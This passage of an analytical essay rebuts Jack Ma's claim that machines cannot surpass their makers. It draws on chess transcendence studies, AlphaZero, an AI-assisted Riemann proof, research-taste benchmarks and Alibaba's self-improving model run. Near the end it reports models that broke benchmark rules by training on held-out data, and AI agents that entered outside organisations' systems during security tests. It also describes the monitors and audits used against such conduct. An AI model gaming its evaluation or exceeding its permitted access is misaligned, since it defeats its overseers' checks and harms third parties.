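So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, although no adviser does better than 60%. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98% of the time. Independence matters, because three advisers who always make the same mistakes are no better than one. It also matters that they are right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

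In chess, the vote mainly removed occasional blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-cap model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but most of the gain came from a small number of positions. This fits how weaker players usually lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making one bad mistake.

The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices are less varied, so their mistakes are more alike. A 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. Players under the higher cap did choose less varied moves, which supports this explanation, although the researchers could check only positions that came up more than 100 times.

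They caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised. The experiment refutes the idea that an imitator can be no better than the best person it imitates, but it does not show an imitator going far beyond people, as AlphaGo Zero did.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could surpass the people behind its data. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied, so the right answer tended to be the most common.

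Real experts often share the same misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. A model can then learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and cover more subjects than any one of them. Their last case was a question that no single expert could answer because it required facts from two different experts. A model can answer it by learning how facts combine instead of memorising each answer. In all these cases, the experts had to differ enough from one another.

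In these experiments, a model may only be pooling what people know, and humanity as a whole may still be smarter. But that claim is weaker than Ma's premise that people can't create anything smarter than themselves, because no individual person has the whole group's knowledge either.

### What the car comparison concedes

Ma answered all the results from games with his comparison to racing a car on foot. He said that people designed Go to play with one another, and that he would be happy to watch two computers play.

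The comparison with cars correctly implies that winning at one task is not general intelligence. A car can outrun a person without being an athlete, and Deep Blue could only play chess. AlphaZero was only somewhat broader. DeepMind used the same learning method for three games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that mastered chess could not play Go. The comparison also fits people's reasons for playing. They still enjoy chess even though computers can beat them, just as they still run even though cars are faster.

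But the car example also undermines Ma's main claim. People built the car and it is faster than they are, so a made thing can exceed its makers at the task they made it for. If choosing good moves in Go takes any intelligence, then people have made something that exceeds them in at least one kind of intelligence. Ma could reply that it takes none, and that computers win at Go by brute power, as cars win races. But that would be moving the goal posts, which Musk had complained about.

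The two cases also differ in that a runner cannot learn to run better by studying a car. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether chess players could learn from AlphaZero. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found patterns that the human games lacked. They then searched the network's internal numbers for concepts behind its choices. They kept a concept only if it was new compared with the human games and if they could teach it to another AI program, which showed that the concept was useful.

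Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further positions. All four improved. Four people is a small group, and some of the improvement could be due to practice or chance. Still, it suggests that AlphaZero had found ideas about chess that the best human players lacked but could understand once they saw them, which makes it more like a stronger player than like a car.

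The way these programs learned also challenges Ma's distinction between knowledge-driven "clever" computers and experience-driven "smart" people. "Clever" describes Deep Blue quite well, since people supplied most of its chess knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go and got all its skill from playing. By Ma's own definition, it was smart at Go. Ma could reasonably answer that he meant the experience of living a life, which is much broader than millions of games on one board. But that distinction concerns the range of a machine's experience, and being made by people does not limit that range.

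## What machines have done since 2019

Ma named nothing when Musk asked him what humans do better, but his other remarks suggest some possible answers. He treated invention as something only people do, and he thought that experience gives people a kind of judgment machines lack and that wisdom comes from the heart. In 2019, most of the counterexamples Musk could offer were board games. Language models have since produced results in all these areas, though some of the results are much easier to interpret than others.

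### Discovery in mathematics

Mathematics is a strict test of invention, because a program can't look up a proof that nobody has found. The most famous open problem in the subject was the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum has a finite value when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other complex number except 1. Riemann hypothesized that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that such errors grow hardly faster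 than the square root of x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

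Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart to that setting in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument descends from an older proof of a similar statement about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. That proof relies on functions that vanish several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this with a chain of about √X operations called theta lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

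The machine was stronger than the person in the hardest part of this work, which should not have happened if AI cannot surpass the humans who invented it. A defender of Ma could still fairly say that the person and the machine did the work together.

That result was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October alone, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Three proofs had to be withdrawn within days. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. This is relevant to creativity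 because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many cases, while a general proof usually has to cover infinitely many.

Roman Sauer was one of the mathematicians who sent their reactions to Proofs and Prompts for *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that he considered extremely different. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from a distant branch of mathematics. A human had used it first, so the model did not create its solutions from nothing. But Sauer also repeated the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. The solutions also carried knowledge from one field to another, which Zuckerberg had said in 2016 that people could do and a Go program could not.

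Mathematicians do not yet have a readable explanation of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, perhaps very soon. For now, people know that the hypothesis is true without really knowing why, which is close to the situation in Musk's comparison with chimpanzees.

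Ma answered the Go results by saying that people designed the game to play with one another. That answer doesn't help his argument much in mathematics. As djbinder points out, mathematics is cumulative and a theorem stays proved, so once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

### Judgment from experience

Ma called people smart because they learn from experience. Research depends on a similar ability, because researchers have to decide what to try next based on what has worked and failed so far. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, which included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The human and model participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI program wrote and ran the code for all of them, so that programming skill would not count.

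Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field first, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was very likely more efficient than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain margin. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

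The experience was a few days' work on one problem, and the tasks came with quick, reliable scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks that could be chance.

The strongest experts also had a habit that would have supported Ma's case. They first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

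Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality. They used a model to classify 540 final submissions from the models, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens the result as evidence for a human advantage. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known parts in new ways.

Choosing which problem deserves attention is a separate skill, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure. Anthropic built a test of something close to it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers about which proposal in each pair is better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these choices only about 77% of the time. Since the test treats human preferences as the right answers, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks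 wherever it disagreed with them. This kind of test could therefore never show that a machine was wiser than people.

### Matters of the heart

Psychologists often test emotional intelligence by describing someone in an upsetting situation and asking what that person feels or which response would help most. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and two colleagues gave five such tests to six language models. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies.

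These tests measure knowledge about emotions. They do not show that the models feel anything, and were not designed to. Picking the best of several written answers is also much easier than comforting a grieving friend. Ma could say that the models are only clever about feelings, and by his own definitions he might be right.

But Ma said wisdom comes from the heart. If a machine without one picks the more helpful response more often than people do, at least part of what people call emotional wisdom doesn't require a heart.

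### What people still do better

Musk's challenge did have good answers in late 2026, including reliability at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

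Part of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). People make careless mistakes too, but someone who can count the mugs in one picture can normally count them in the next, and a user who relies on a model needs the same consistency from it.

Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped the models much less than it did with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly breaks down 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Misperception caused 53% of them and faulty abstract reasoning only 5%.

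OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human participants in every real-scene category of *FlowBench* (2026), a set of questions about where things are and how they move. People were especially weak at judging whether objects lay within a given distance of each other, where they got 71.3% right and the model got 85.6%. People still beat all the standard models on simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so these comparisons are rough.

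The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought for far less time. Ma's mosquito would have been a good example of this, since its tiny brain is enough to find a person in the dark and land on them. But Ma was defending human wisdom, and people largely share these abilities with other animals. People's having invented computers is also no reason to expect them to stay ahead at seeing and moving.

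### Whether "smart" is something a test can detect

Taken literally, Ma's "experience-driven" can be tested by checking whether a system makes better decisions as it gains experience. AlphaGo Zero did so at Go, and recent models do so over the course of a research task, so the disagreement is about the range of tasks at which machines are smart.

Ma may instead have meant that being smart requires a human heart or a human life. He would then be right by definition, but his claim would no longer predict anything. A machine could run a company better than Ma did, or outwit everyone who built it, without counting as smart. It might also take control of people without being smart in this sense, so the last step of his argument would fail.

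Ma could more reasonably argue that wisdom is a real ability that shows only over years, in how a person handles a marriage or a failing business, where nobody can write an answer key in advance. Short tests would miss it, so the results so far would be little evidence of whether machines have it. That argument would leave open a possibility that Ma had ruled out.

### Computers that improve computers

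Ma said he had never seen a computer invent a human being, and none has. The maker premise also applies to anything else a machine makes, including another machine. Alibaba, which Ma co-founded, now reports progress on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself and that version repeats the process.

Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Alibaba presented a self-training run of its language model Qwen3.8-Max at its Apsara conference in Hangzhou that September. The model set up its own training process, built the training data, designed experiments and found its own weaknesses. The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective rounds without human participation. The new version scored 45 on an index of model ability, up from 40. Alibaba attributes the gain to self-improvement and other training techniques, so it is unclear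 how much the model achieved alone.

The model also worked on the hardware and software that AI depends on. It adapted the software that runs a newer Qwen model to an Alibaba chip it had never encountered, which raised the chip's output by 96%. In another project, it started from a written specification for one chip component and worked for over 60 hours, calling design tools more than 10,000 times. The resulting layout took up 42% less area.

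People had built the original model and the tools, and a rise of five points is modest. But if even some of those 33 rounds produced a better model than the one that did the work, the premise also fails when the maker is a machine. Von Neumann had already argued that a machine above a certain threshold could build one more complex than itself. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and added that this includes making better AI. Mowshowitz quotes the comment, which is close to Ashby's point that selection needs only variation and a usable test.

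In his keynote speech, covered in Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, forecast that machine thinking could reach 1,000 times the human total. By his estimate, as Li quotes it, machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as people, so their thinking would have to increase more than 33,000-fold (1,000/0.03). Machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking (1,000 parts in 1,001), the same share that Wu says they already do of physical work.

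This figure describes the quantity of thinking, and a thousand times as much is not necessarily better, although more attempts do lead to better results wherever a test can pick out the good ones. Wu separately predicted that top-level thinking would become a commodity, with millions of AI experts in every field. His company sells the chips and cloud computing that would supply this thinking.

Ma told Alibaba staff in April 2025 that the aim was to make machines "understand humans, to think like us and do things we can't" (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*). This is very different from calling the computer "just a toy".

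Twelve days before Wu's speech, Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, said that AI will not, cannot and should not replace people. In Chen's report for Yicai, *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声* (2026), Wang compares AI to the telescope, which let people see further than the naked eye and seemed a challenge to them until they put it to use. Wang therefore accepts that a tool can exceed its maker, so his argument does not need the maker premise. Unlike a telescope, however, Qwen3.8-Max spent a month acting on its own results. Wang also needs to defend "cannot" and "should not" separately, because the first is about what AI is able to do and the second is about what people ought to choose.

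### From making to control

Ma concluded in Shanghai that machines could never control people. Making a machine gives its makers some power over it, since they decide what to build and can include a way to turn it off. After that, their control depends on whether they can predict what the machine will do and stop it in time.

Modern AI is harder to predict than ordinary software. Programmers write each instruction in an ordinary program, but the makers of a language model write a training procedure that sets billions of numbers nobody fully understands. They steer this process largely by rewarding some results over others, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways they did not want.

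Jaffe and Sherburn had a small version of this problem. They forbade training on the data set aside for checking progress in all their tasks, yet this was the violation in a third of the submissions they threw out for breaking the rules. They blocked certain commands, had AI monitors read the messages passing between the two programs, and audited every run afterwards. The audit found no violations in the leading models' final submissions, so this kind of control can work, but it took careful design and a lot of checking. Much worse failures happened elsewhere in 2026, when AI agents from several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests.

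People can be outperformed by a machine and still control it. The designer in Scientific American's 1950 example could still weaken the chess program that beat him. It is much harder to know whether people could do the same to a system that was superhuman at most tasks and might anticipate the attempt, and having built it would not settle the question.

Ma's 2025 remarks to his staff fit this record better than what he told Musk. He said technologists had a responsibility to make sure AI knows and supports humankind, which suggests that inventing AI does not ensure this by itself.
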